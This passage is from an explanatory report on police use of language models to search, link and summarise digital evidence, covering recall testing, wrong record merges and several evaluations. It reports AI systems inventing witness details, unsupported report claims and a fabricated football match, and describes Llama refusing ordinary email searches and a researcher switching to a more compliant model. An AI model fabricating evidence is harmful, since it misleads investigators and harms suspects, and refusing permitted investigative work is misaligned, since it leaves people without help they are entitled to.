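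A second test used tweets that nobody had filtered by keyword. The LLMs found 69–97% of the tweets that a human had labelled as opioid-related, while six published lists of drug terms found 5–39%. Most of the lists produced fewer false alarms than the LLMs. In one case, the models correctly flagged a tweet that the human had marked as irrelevant, which mentioned "actavis", the name of a company that used to make a codeine cough syrup.

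The models had more trouble with new slang. The researchers replaced the drug words in 80 opioid-related tweets with the names of Pokémon characters, which forced the models to rely on context. Average recall fell to 59%, although 98% of the tweets they flagged were correct. A group that invents its own code words could therefore hide many of its messages from these models, and a detective who saw only the flagged messages would have no reason to suspect that others had been missed.

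Some models also refuse to process some of the material. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that GPT-5's online service rejected 6,149 of 175,430 scam text messages (3.5%) as inappropriate content. Carpenter and colleagues counted every refusal or technical error as "not opioid-related". This did little harm in their study because the models had mostly refused tweets about violence or sex that had nothing to do with opioids. But in an assault investigation, the violent messages on a seized phone may be the evidence police need. A police tool should put refused messages on a separate list for an officer to read.

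*Scout* (Murtuza, 2025) presents a prototype of the same name that uses LLMs to suggest which files an investigator should open first. It covers emails, office documents, recordings, images, video and captured network traffic. Meta's Llama models often treated searching private emails as unethical or illegal, so Murtuza switched to Hermes 3, a more compliant model built on Llama.

Murtuza gives examples of what Scout flagged, such as a document he had planted with a creation date in the future. But he withheld accuracy figures because the models' output varies between runs. That variation is a good reason to repeat the test and publish the range, since a few successes don't show how much the tool overlooks. Murtuza warns of a large possibility of misses and says that investigators must still examine all the remaining files. If they do, a miss delays the discovery of evidence, but nobody may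 ever find it if officers read only what the tool flags.

### Precision, recall and the misses nobody sees

In an invented example, a phone holds 100,000 messages, of which 500 are relevant to the case. A tool flags 1,500 messages, including 450 of the relevant ones, so it misses 50 relevant messages and wrongly flags 1,050 others.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
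| Set aside | 50 | 98,450 | 98,500 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

precision = relevant items flagged / all items flagged = 450 / 1,500 = 30%

recall = relevant items flagged / all relevant items = 450 / 500 = 90%

A supplier could also describe this tool as 98.9% accurate, because it sorted 98,900 of the 100,000 messages correctly. That figure is almost meaningless here, because a tool that flagged nothing would be 99.5% accurate.

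The detective who reads the flagged messages soon notices the 1,050 false alarms and may complain about them, but nobody complains about the 50 misses in the set-aside pile. If the supplier responds by making the tool flag fewer messages, the detective will see fewer false alarms, but the tool will probably miss more relevant messages, and everyone involved may believe it has improved.

LLMs can still have low recall. In tests on selecting studies for scientific reviews, *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) found that 46 of 54 LLM classifications missed more than half of the relevant papers. The share missed ranged from 14% to 100%, depending on the model and the review. The strong results on drug slang are therefore not enough to assume high recall on a different task.

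Reading the flagged messages more carefully can't reveal relevant messages that were missed, so someone has to check the set-aside pile. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two collections with identical flagged items. In one, nothing in the set-aside pile is relevant, and in the other, everything is. Because the flagged items are the same, no calculation based on them alone can tell the two collections apart.

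### Sampling the set-aside pile

Lawyers in civil litigation have dealt for years with the risk that a search will miss relevant documents, since each side may have to search huge collections for documents the other has requested. After software has sorted the documents, reviewers read a random sample of those it rejected to estimate how many relevant ones eluded the search. This is called an elusion test.

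Suppose an officer draws 3,000 messages at random from the 98,500 in the example. The chance that the sample contains none of the 50 relevant ones is about

(1 − 50 / 98,500)^3,000 ≈ 22%

The formula allows the same message to come up twice. Without repeats, the chance is about 21%, so more than one time in five the officer would find nothing and might conclude that the tool had missed nothing.

A clean sample does support a weaker conclusion. The officer can calculate the largest share of relevant messages in the pile that would still give at least a 5% chance of a clean sample:

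1 − 0.05^(1 / 3,000) ≈ 0.1%

At 95% confidence, the tool may therefore have missed up to about 98 relevant messages out of 98,500, and its recall could be as low as 450 / (450 + 98), or about 82%. The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating this limit. If a sample of n items contains no relevant ones, the upper limit on the proportion of relevant items is roughly 3 / n.

In this example, the most likely result is one relevant message in the sample, which would happen about a third of the time. The upper limit then rises to about 156 misses, and recall could be as low as 74%. A larger sample would give a tighter limit, but to halve the limit, an officer needs a sample roughly twice as large. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing which set-aside items to check can avoid this basic trade-off.

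Their guarantee also requires the team to fix the tool's settings before opening the sample. If an officer finds a missed message and rewrites the prompt to catch it, the officer can't use that sample to certify the new version and must draw a fresh one. The reader must also label every sampled message correctly. For phone messages, the reader needs to see the surrounding conversation, because a message like "ok bring it" is impossible to judge alone.

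Scaling up a sample can change a result greatly, as in Carpenter and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on tweets containing "lean", the name of a codeine drink. GPT-4 found 199 of the 236 tweets that the researchers had labelled as opioid-related, a recall of 84%. But they had labelled only a random 2.25% of the tweets that GPT-4 judged irrelevant, and seven of those were relevant. Scaled up to all the tweets judged irrelevant, seven becomes about 310 missed tweets, and recall falls to around 37%. Because seven is a small count, the true recall could plausibly be between 23% and 56%. The same selective labelling may have inflated the 69–97% recall in the test without keywords. The "smack" figures don't have this problem, because a researcher labelled every tweet.

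Comparing a tool with human readers is also difficult in legal review. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a study of 45,004 documents from the archive of an opioid manufacturer. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while a 24-person team using older machine-learning software found 64%. Both figures are estimates from a random sample of 1,000 documents, of which an expert judged 73 relevant. Because so few were relevant, the 95% confidence interval for the AI tool is wide, from 78% to 94%.

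Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) and rejected the comparison. The 64% counted only documents that both the older software and the junior reviewers had accepted, while the 88% counted everything the AI tool had flagged. When they applied the reviewers' decisions to both, the older software reached 64% and the AI tool 59.5%. Without those decisions, the older software reached 97% and the AI tool 88%. Much of the AI tool's apparent advantage therefore came from removing a human review step that had rejected relevant documents.

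The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they had accepted. A recall figure therefore partly measures how closely a tool agrees with one particular reader. People often disagree about relevance, so the differences don't prove that either side was careless. For a police sample, it would be sensible to have two officers label the messages separately and then discuss where they disagree.

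Cormack and Grossman also found that the AI tool offered only two usable cut-offs, one broad and one strict. At the broad setting, which produced the 88%, about seven in ten flagged documents were irrelevant. The older software could rank all the documents, so a reviewer could continue down the list until relevant ones became rare. Police would benefit from the same feature, since the right place to stop differs between a murder inquiry and a shoplifting case.

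### Would anyone have read the rest?

Calder and colleagues defend imperfect video search on the grounds that finding something is better than finding nothing, and the same argument applies to phone messages. In the invented example, an officer with time to read 1,500 messages who picked them at random would find seven or eight relevant ones. The tool's list contains 450, so its 50 misses are a small drawback by comparison. A keyword search would do better than random picking, so a force should compare the tool with the searches its officers already run, though the tool may still find far more.

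The argument that material would otherwise go unread is much weaker for a small collection. *Innovations in natural language processing* describes a test by the University of Warwick and the Forensic Capability Network, a British police body, in which a model searched 456 messages for aggressive language. It found three phrases in just over a minute, about 21 times faster than an average human investigator, so a person could have read all the messages in less than half an hour.

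At the same speed, roughly 20 messages a minute, larger collections look like this:

| Collection | Reading time for one officer |
|---|---|
| 3,000 messages (the sample in the example) | 2.5 hours |
| 28,000 messages | 23 hours, or about three working days |
| 140,000 messages | 117 hours, or about three working weeks |

The reading speed comes from one small test, and a tired officer would read more slowly. Still, the table shows that no officer could read 140,000 messages before a 36-hour deadline. The case for automation is less clear for 28,000 messages, about the number that DRAGON-Spotter, a British tool for detecting online grooming, processed in ten hours during a police trial. The tool detects 82% of sexual language. In a serious child abuse case, three days of reading might be worth it to find the rest.

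Officers reading everything themselves isn't perfect either, as the legal reviewers showed. But the argument that nobody would read all the material anyway is weakest for small collections, and a force can easily avoid relying on it there by setting a size below which officers read everything. Without such a rule, the argument can become self-fulfilling. Officers who now read all 5,000 messages on a phone may start using the tool to save time, and after a few years the force can truthfully say that nobody reads phones of that size in full.

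The wording of the case file also matters. If an officer writes "phone examined, nothing further of relevance", a colleague will assume that somebody checked the 98,500 unread messages, and the defence may rely on the note when deciding whether to ask for more material. "Software searched the phone and an officer read 1,500 messages" is more accurate and leaves open the possibility of going back to the rest.

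### Searches built around one suspect

Recall measures the share of items fitting the query that a search finds, so a search with perfect recall can still miss the evidence that matters most. Suppose police suspect Liam of a burglary and search his friends' phones for "messages showing that Liam took part". One friend wrote to another, "went in round the back, L never turned up". An LLM that follows the instruction literally will label this message "no" because it doesn't show that Liam took part, even though it helps to clear him and implicates the friend who wrote it.

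Vector search has a similar bias. A query that names Liam and the burglary ranks passages about them higher, so a conversation in which two other people divide the money may appear far down the list. The Korean prompt covered criminal activity in general rather than one person, but it could still exclude an alibi such as "I was at mum's all night", because that message describes nothing criminal. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing theory, makes it harder for investigators to notice such gaps, and the police may have a duty to disclose the missing message to the defence.

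Officers can reduce the problem by asking about the event before the person, for example "who was near the house that night?" They can then run the same search for every other plausible suspect, and have the LLM label separately the material that supports the suspicion and the material that weakens it. The officer who samples the set-aside pile should also look for anything relevant to the burglary, whether or not it fits the original query. Otherwise, the officer could read the message about Liam and return it to the pile.

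## Linking people, events and cases

A search may find the message "L's got the van", but it can't establish who L is or whether a witness saw the same van an hour later. Linking tools are meant to answer such questions by joining items from separate sources. A wrong link is hard to notice because both items can be genuine even when the connection between them is false.

### From raw text to a graph

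Linking starts when software extracts names, phone numbers, places and times. Simple pattern-matching finds anything with a fixed format, such as an email address. An LLM can also recognise "my cousin's place behind the station" as a location. The tool then stores the results as a graph, a network of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In ADFIR's *Model for digital evidence extraction to graph representation* (2026), from a Slovak digital forensics project, nodes represent things such as devices, users and files, and edges represent connections, interactions or causes.

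Suppose police are investigating a burglary and have four items:

- A message sent at 9:07pm from a number ending 412 to one ending 730: "L's got the van, meet at the lockup at 10".
- A call record showing that 412 rang a number ending 905 at 9:52pm.
- A police record that lists 905 as the number of a man called Liam Shaw.
- A witness statement: "Around ten I saw a white van by the Mill Lane garages."

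A linking tool could build this graph from them:

| Link | Source | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| 412 sent a message to 730 | Message record | Stated |
| 412 called 905 | Call record | Stated |
| 905 belongs to Liam Shaw | Police record | Stated, but may be out of date |
| L has a van | Message | Stated by the sender, who may be wrong or lying |
| A white van was by the Mill Lane garages around ten | Witness statement | Stated |
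| L is Liam Shaw | Message, call and police record | Inferred |
| "The lockup" is the Mill Lane garages | Message and witness statement | Inferred |
| L's van is the white van | Message and witness statement | Inferred |
| Liam Shaw was at the garages around ten | The three inferences above | Inferred |

"Stated" means only that a source contains the link, not that the link is true. The call record also connects two phones, not two people, since someone else may have been using either one.

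The last row would interest a detective most, but it has the weakest support. If each of the three inferences before it had an 80% chance of being right, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were right would be only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if all three were right, someone else may have driven the van. If the tool draws every link as the same solid line, Liam's presence at the garages looks as certain as the phone call.

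### Entity resolution and wrong merges

The link between L and Liam Shaw is an example of entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person, vehicle, address or account. The software usually first puts names, dates and phone numbers into a common format. It then compares pairs of records field by field and scores each pair. A match on a rare value, such as a full phone number, should count for more than a match on the surname Smith. The software merges pairs that score above a set threshold.

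Two million records form about two trillion possible pairs, so most tools compare only records that already have something in common, such as a postcode. They miss a true match if the person has moved and the records share none of the other details used to select pairs. An LLM can help match nicknames and foreign names that have several English spellings, but it may also treat a plausible match as established.

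Suppose a father and son are both called Daniel Reed and live at the same address. The father has an old robbery conviction, and the son has witnessed a stabbing. If the tool merges their records, the conviction will appear on the son's record, and the graph will connect him to his father's former associates. A later search for robbers in the area will return him, and a summary may describe him to prosecutors as a convicted robber. An officer who opens the source will find a real conviction for a Daniel Reed at the right address, so the officer has to compare dates of birth to find the mistake, not just check that the record exists.

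Merges can also form chains. Record A shares a phone number with record B, and B shares an address with record C, so the software merges all three even though A and C have nothing in common. Such chains form quite easily because phone companies reassign old numbers and tenants move out.

Raising the threshold for merging records prevents some wrong merges but causes more correct ones to be missed. One offender's history may then remain split between "Mohammed Khan" and "Muhammad Kahn", so a detective sees two people with short records.

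### Why most matches in a large database may be wrong

Suppose a tool compares a description of a suspect with 2,000,000 records and wrongly matches 1 in 100,000. It also finds the one record for the right person.

wrong matches ≈ 2,000,000 / 100,000 = 20

chance that any one match is right ≈ 1 / (20 + 1) ≈ 5%

A supplier could truthfully say that the tool rejects 99.999% of the wrong records, even though about 20 of the 21 people it returns have nothing to do with the crime. This base-rate problem arises because true matches are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces more false matches than true ones.

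The size of the search makes a great difference. The table assumes that the tool is the same each time and that the right person is among the records.

| Records searched | Expected wrong matches | True matches | Chance that any one match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 2,000,000 | 20 | 1 | 5% |

A detective who compares the description with 2,000 people known to have been near the scene can give a match far more weight than one who searches a national database. Joining more databases makes it more likely that the right person is included, but it also adds false matches, and the law may limit which databases can be joined. If the right person is in none of the databases, all 20 or so matches are wrong.

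### Two tests of graphs built by language models

Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, tested extraction and linking on a 13 GB copy of a phone's contents. The phone came from competitions run by Cellebrite, a company that makes tools for extracting phone data, and belonged to a fictional suspect in a car-theft scheme. It held data from 61 apps in 2,864 databases. The researchers converted the databases into rows of text and sampled every sixth row to limit the volume. GPT-4 looked for twelve kinds of item, including names, email addresses, times and messages, and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 10.

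Altogether, the researchers processed 2,000 rows and checked the results against the competition's answers and expert analysis.

| Output | Total | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted items | 42 | 40 | 95.2% |
| Merged records | 26 | 24 | 92.3% |
| Links in the graph | 72 | 68 | 94.4% |

Most of the links were fairly easy. Twenty-six connected a Google search to the browser or to the time of the search, and all were correct. Links between an email address and an app matter more in an investigation because they can attribute an account to a person, and two of the five were wrong. In one of these errors, GPT-4 linked an address to Twitter because the two appeared together in the data, although no log supported the connection.

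The merging was also easier than the Daniel Reed problem because the software combined items from the same database row, so it didn't have to decide whether two separate rows described one person. Even so, two of the 26 merged records were wrong.

Khatiwala and colleagues also report 100% recall, but they assumed the model had missed nothing and did not measure recall. They tested one phone, built for a competition with clues for people to find, so accuracy could be quite different on an ordinary phone or on several linked phones.

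Investigators also need to be careful with the confidence scores. In one example, the original row contains "heisenbergercarro@gmail.com" and the cleaned version has "heisenbergcarro@gmail.com", with a confidence of 10 out of 10. This may be a typing error in the paper, but if the model dropped the two letters, it produced a different account's address. The system gives each item a code identifying the device, file, table and row it came from, so an investigator can look up the original spelling.

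DF-graph, Lee and colleagues' system for answering questions about messages, uses both recorded and inferred links. The recorded links show the order of messages, which ones reply to others and which share a sender. GPT-4o then compares pairs of messages and infers whether one causes, supports, mentions or contradicts the other. These inferred links can change between runs.

GPT-4o's answers cite message numbers, and DF-graph also displays a path through the graph from the evidence to the conclusion. The software reconstructs this path after generating the answer, so the path shows how the evidence could lead to the conclusion, not how GPT-4o reached it. If any step on the path is a "causes" link that the model inferred, the whole argument depends on that inference being correct.

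Eight forensic professionals tried DF-graph and three alternatives. Using only the generated answers, they reached the correct conclusion 78.1% of the time with DF-graph and 56.2% with ordinary vector search. They also agreed in 90.6% of ratings that DF-graph's answers were based on the messages. But an automatic measure of how well the retrieved messages supported the answers was almost the same for the two systems, at 0.561 and 0.542 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each task involved about 500 messages and took an average of 41 seconds with DF-graph, so the professionals can't have read them all. The citations and clear layout may have increased their trust more than the quality of the evidence justified.

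### Assembling a timeline

A timeline arranges the extracted events in order. Conventional software can collect times from phone and computer logs, while an LLM can add events described in ordinary language, such as "just after the match finished". In *SoK*, Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves describe event reconstruction as an attempt to infer past activity from digital traces. A log entry showing that a file changed at 10:04pm, for example, doesn't establish that a person was at the keyboard, because backup software may have changed it.

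An LLM can also create an unsupported order of events by making a vague time exact. If it converts the witness's "around ten" to 10:00pm, the timeline will show the van arriving eight minutes after the 9:52pm call. The witness never said the van came after the call, and it may have arrived before. A tool should store a range, such as 9:45pm to 10:15pm, and show that the two events could have happened in either order. Even a correct order doesn't show that the call caused the van to arrive.

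*GenDFIR* (2024), an early attempt to automate timeline analysis of cyber incidents, concluded that LLMs were not yet fully accurate. Models have improved greatly since then, but they still cannot recover an exact time that a witness never knew.

Testing these timelines requires a known correct answer. In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) propose a standard test modelled on the US government's programme for testing forensic software. The test includes a dataset, a way to generate the timeline and a set of correct answers, and they tried it on ChatGPT. A common dataset would let police compare products on the same evidence.

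The recommended scores, BLEU and ROUGE, are less suitable because they mainly measure shared wording. If the correct entry is "Dan called Liam at 9:52pm" and the model writes "Liam called Dan at 9:52pm", the simplest form of ROUGE gives a score of 100% because both sentences contain the same words, although the caller is wrong. A better measure for police use would be whether each event has the right people, time and place, and whether the events are in the right order.

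### Comparing witness statements

An LLM can compare statements by splitting each one into separate claims, grouping the claims about the same point, and labelling each pair as agreeing, contradicting or neither. A detective with 40 statements could then see every description of a van side by side.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of claims. If each of the 40 statements contains 50 claims, there are almost two million pairs of claims from different witnesses. A model that wrongly labelled 1 pair in 10,000 as a contradiction would produce nearly 200 false contradictions. Grouping the claims by subject first reduces the number of comparisons, but a tool may then miss contradictions between claims in different groups.

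The labels also need narrow definitions. A witness who doesn't mention a second man hasn't contradicted one who does, since the first may have had a worse view. "Dark coat" and "navy jacket" may describe the same clothing. Even real contradictions can come from honest mistakes, so a label gives investigators a reason to ask another question but doesn't show that someone lied.

Agreement can also mislead. In one of DF-graph's examples, taken from its chat version of *Crime and Punishment*, a character says, "I only wanted to have the means of living." Another replies, "Yes, poverty drives a man to madness and crime." The system labels this pair "supports". The second speaker agrees with the sentiment but adds no independent knowledge of what happened, so a detective shouldn't count the reply as corroboration.

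Copies of one report create the same illusion. Suppose one caller tells police that a red car left the burglary. The operator enters it in the incident log, an officer copies it into the crime report, and the details then reach an intelligence report and a briefing. Counting the original call, the collection now has five items that link the red car to the burglary, but only one person saw the car.

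Counting the same report more than once can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose that before the call, the car was as likely to be involved as not, and that such a report is twice as likely if it was involved. One report raises the probability from 50% to 67%. If a tool treats the five items as independent, it doubles the odds five times, giving 32 to 1, or 97%. Software can detect copies with identical wording, but officers paraphrase, and LLM summaries reword the claim again. The tool therefore needs to trace each claim to the person or device that first supplied it and count that source once.

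### Linking offences across cases

Police also look for separate offences that the same person may have committed. Lima and Karabiyik (2024), in *Advancing Crime Linkage Analysis with Machine Learning*, review this work, which assumes that an offender behaves similarly from one crime to the next, and differently enough from other offenders to be recognisable. Forcing a rear window, for example, is a weak link between burglaries because many burglars do it.

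Databases for linking crimes existed long before LLMs. The FBI started its Violent Criminal Apprehension Program in 1985 to find connections that separate police agencies had missed, and Canada and several other countries use a similar system called ViCLAS. Both depend on people describing each crime in standard codes. In a Canadian experiment that Lima and Karabiyik cite, officers coding the same scenarios agreed only 38% of the time for homicide and 25% for sexual assault. Two crimes by one offender could therefore look different because different officers coded them.

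An LLM could apply the same coding instructions to every report, which might reduce this variation. But it can't code a detail the officer never wrote down, and it may repeat the same mistake across thousands of cases. Human judgement isn't a reliable standard for comparison. In another experiment in the review, students were better than police personnel at linking serial offences, and a simple statistical model did better than both.

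Other tools compare the text of reports directly, often by turning them into vectors as search tools do. Two reports may then look similar because the same officer wrote them or because both follow a template. Some words also carry bias. One method in the review analysed emergency calls and treated "black" as a feature of how offenders operated, regardless of whether the caller meant a person, a coat or a car. Some studies linked offences more effectively by the distance between them than by the offender's methods.

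A false link between offences can lead police to rule out a guilty person, as well as harm an innocent one. Suppose police wrongly decide that the same man committed two rapes. A suspect who committed the first has a solid alibi for the second, so detectives rule him out of both.

### South Korea's investigative data system

South Korea's National Police Agency began distributing a linking system to frontline investigators on August 31, 2026. Financial News' *AI analyzes massive investigation records* (2026) reports that the system converts bank, phone and card records into a common format, which investigators had done by hand with tools such as Excel. It then displays connections as networks, timelines and maps, and automatically generates a report. The agency intends it for voice phishing (telephone fraud), drug offences and financial crime. Development began in July 2022 and included 12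 rounds of feedback and 30 pilot demonstrations.

It is unclear how much the system relies on generative AI. MLex's *South Korean police deploy AI system to analyze investigative data* (2026) refers to "AI algorithms and visual analysis", and neither account mentions a language model. Conventional software can do all the listed tasks, including filling in a standard report, so the system is good evidence that police use automated linking nationwide, but not that they use LLMs for it. Neither account gives an error rate for the links.

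The Korean police use an LLM in a separate system, KICS-AI, which runs on the LG group's EXAONE model and helps draft investigative documents such as warrant applications. It became available to investigators at police stations nationwide in November 2025, according to Financial News' *Police Introduce Investigation Support AI Nationwide* (2025). Bizhankook's *Prosecution to Introduce Generative AI for Digital Evidence Analysis* reports that prosecutors are developing another system, which would apply LLMs and RAG to digital evidence, and plan to complete it in January 2027.

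Six investigators in Gyeonggi Nambu, the southern part of the province around Seoul, built CHAID, a smaller Korean tool that uses explicit rules to follow money between bank accounts. It suggests which accounts to check first and gives the reasons for rating an account as risky, while the investigator makes the final decision. The force says a new investigator now needs about nine minutes to analyse an account instead of eight hours, according to 김 (2026), in *8시간 걸리던 계좌분석 9분 만에 끝… 수사현장 들어온 AI*. That figure doesn't measure whether the flagged accounts belong to criminals. But an investigator can examine a stated rule and reject it, which is harder with a link that an LLM inferred from a conversation.

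### Checking a link before acting on it

Every link should carry a label showing whether it was stated in a source, inferred by a person or inferred by software. On a diagram, solid lines could show stated links and dashed lines inferred ones. Any report that uses a link should also keep its label. For example, "Liam Shaw was at the garages" should read "Liam Shaw may have been at the garages, if he is the L in the message and the message refers to the same place and van".

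The tool should keep the exact passages that support each link and preserve separate copies of the original records when it merges them. An officer who discovers that the merged records belong to two different people named Daniel Reed can then undo the merge. The tool should also list every later link, search result and report that relied on the merged record, because separating the records won't correct a summary that another officer has already received.

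Before officers arrest someone or search a home because of an inferred link, they should confirm the link with evidence from an independent source. For Liam, that might be number-plate camera records or phone location data, but not a second police report based on the same message. In the base-rate example, suppose a further check confirms the right person and wrongly passes 1 in 20 of the others. That check would cut the 20 wrong matches to about one, so a remaining match would have a roughly 50% chance of being right. A second check of the same quality would raise that to about 95%, but only if the two checks don't tend to make the same mistakes. A second LLM reading the same records would rarely meet that condition.

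## Summaries, answers and suggested leads

In under a minute, an LLM can write a page telling a detective who takes over a case what happened, who was involved and what to do next. A supervisor or prosecutor may read only that page. Even when the search found the right passages and every link between them is sound, the page can be wrong because the LLM can introduce errors when it writes.

### From passages to prose

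A RAG tool builds its prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the officer's question. The passages influence the answer, but the model can still write something that has no basis in them. Its training included huge numbers of reports and stories, so it can fill a gap in the evidence with whatever usually comes next in such texts. In many tools the model also writes the citations, and it can attach a real reference to a claim that the source doesn't support.

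Suppose an officer in the burglary case asks, "When did Liam Shaw arrive at the garages?" The tool retrieves the message "L's got the van, meet at the lockup at 10" and the witness's sighting of a white van around ten. The model answers that Liam Shaw arrived at about 10pm in a white van, and cites both items. Both cited passages exist, but neither names Liam or mentions anyone arriving. The question implied that he went there, and the model supplied a time. A better answer would be that no source places him at the garages.

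If a case file is too long for one prompt, the tool may summarise it in parts and then summarise the summaries. Another risk is that this process loses details whose relevance depends on a different part of the file. For example, the summary of part two may leave out a white van because it seems irrelevant, even though part seven records that a suspect hired one.

Suggested leads combine the facts of the case with steps that investigators usually take. A suggestion such as "Collect the camera footage from Mill Lane" is neither true nor false, so an officer can check only the reason for it. The more serious risk is a missing suggestion. If the list leaves out a taxi office whose camera deletes its footage after two weeks, the footage may be gone before anyone thinks to ask for it.

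South Yorkshire Police has built a prototype that produces most of these outputs. According to the Police STAR Fund, which supported the project, the prototype writes short and detailed summaries, identifies people and their roles, builds timelines and highlights inconsistencies. It also compares the evidence with the "points to prove", the elements of an offence that the prosecution must establish. The project team forecasts that a developed version could halve the time officers spend preparing case files.

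### Invented details in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire Constabulary tried ADA on video calls with victims of domestic abuse. The tool transcribed the audio and produced a draft witness statement two or three minutes after the interview. The officer then corrected the draft and the witness signed it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) assessed the tool's first version for the Open University in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*.

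The trial's error log lists several invented details. One draft described a woman as having "average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her. Another gave a man a stocky build and a known history of violence. A third timed a threat at around 18:00, although the witness had given no time. A fourth, about a sighting of two people outside a house, added that the weather was clear and nothing blocked the witness's view. Courts consider visibility when they judge an identification, so this could have made the sighting look more reliable than it was.

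The evaluators also compared the tool's account of one interview with an officer's account of the same interview.

| Point | ADA's draft | Officer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the assault | "A Sunday morning" | Sunday 18 February 2024 |
| What provoked it | The victim had locked their phone | The victim refused to hand over more money |
| Contact with the neck | An attempt to strangle, which the man abandoned | Hands around the neck, without squeezing |
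| The victim's 999 call | The man took the phone and ended the call | The man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand |

Non-fatal strangulation is a separate offence in England and Wales, so the difference between the accounts over the neck could affect the charge. The officer may also have made mistakes, so only the recording could establish which account was right.

Officers told the evaluators that ADA often left out relevant information. Yet it included everyone mentioned on a call, even people who had nothing to do with the offence, such as a victim's new partner. It also used words that witnesses would be unlikely to choose, such as "insidious". Based on the force's figures, the tool appears to have added about 18 minutes of work per incident, although few incidents involved it.

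This is weak evidence about current tools. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared only 14 AI statements with eight human ones, mostly from test transcripts, and invented details became less common as the developer improved version 1. But ADA worked from the whole interview, so better retrieval would not have prevented it from inventing the weather.

### Six reports and 612 claims

In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested the writing step on its own by choosing the evidence and giving it to the models. Their first case used a public copy of data from an Android 13 phone. The researchers extracted and reviewed 2,192 records and defined 27 facts that a complete report should contain.

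The second case was a stress test using 65 technical and background records from an old LG phone that belonged to one of the researchers. Under the study's rules, none of these records justified a finding, so a correct report would have contained no findings.

The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 235B each write one report per case, with instructions to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation and say when the evidence was insufficient. They then split the six reports into 612 single-point claims and checked each one against the evidence.

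| Case and model | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted | Overstated or incomplete | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public phone, Gemini | 156 | 43 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 203 |
| Public phone, Llama | 85 | 56 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 142 |
| Public phone, Qwen | 175 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 202 |
| LG phone, Gemini | 4 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| LG phone, Llama | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| LG phone, Qwen | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
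| All six reports | 424 | 163 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 612 |

"Unsupported" claims are those that the evidence neither established nor contradicted, so some may be true. The evidence supported 71% of the claims, not counting "excluded" text, which made no factual claim.

All three models included all 27 facts in the first case, but 125 of their 547 claims about that phone lacked support. A test that looked only for missing facts would not have detected these unsupported claims.

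The validity of citations varied much more. Gemini gave 168 valid citations out of the 189 required, Qwen gave 145 out of 189, and none of Llama's 135 was valid. An invalid citation may identify a real record in the wrong format or refer to evidence that doesn't exist. Das and colleagues don't report the two separately, so Llama's zero may partly reflect bad formatting. Either way, an officer following the references would have had to search for the evidence.

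In the stress test, the models still made 65 claims. Excluding 17 passages from Llama's report leaves 48, of which 38 were unsupported and one was contradicted. The models often presented technical records as findings.

The study can't show how often LLMs make such errors in ordinary police work. Each model wrote only one report per case, so another run might have produced different results, and the second case was deliberately unusual. The models were also far from the strongest available in 2026. Labelling the claims required judgement, and the first and second assessments disagreed on 118 of the 612 claims. The three doctoral researchers who did the labelling, all co-authors of the study, resolved these disagreements without seeing the competing labels.

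Even so, the results show that a report can contain every required fact and still include many unsupported claims, and that a model told to use only the evidence may not do so. The researchers didn't measure how long checking took, but at one minute per claim, checking Gemini's report on the public phone would take almost three and a half hours.

### A football match that never took place

Das and colleagues had a fixed set of evidence to check against. But when an officer asks a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, the answer may come from the web or from the model's training, and a false result can enter police records with no source to support it.

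That happened before Aston Villa's home match against Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025. On 16 October, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group decided that no away fans should attend. After public criticism, West Midlands Police gave the group a longer written report for its review of the decision on 24 October. In it, the force wrote that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023, in the group stage of the Europa Conference League.

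No such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, Cooke (2026) quotes a police interviewee who called the match "an AI hallucination" from a Copilot search. The claim looked researched because it gave an exact date and competition, although anyone could have checked it against a public fixture list.

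The invented match first appeared in the later report, so it didn't cause the original ban. But according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), AI had already supplied some of the questionable claims in a police letter of 10 October, which described disorder around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. The committee doesn't identify exactly which claims came from AI.

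Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the later report and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The others include the force's claim that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. That bias may also explain why nobody questioned the Copilot result.

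The force then had trouble establishing where the match came from. The chief constable told MPs in December that it came from "social media scraping" and in January that it came from a Google search, before correcting himself in writing. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told the chief constable about it. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police complaints watchdog, announced it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member.

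### How a prompt tilts a summary

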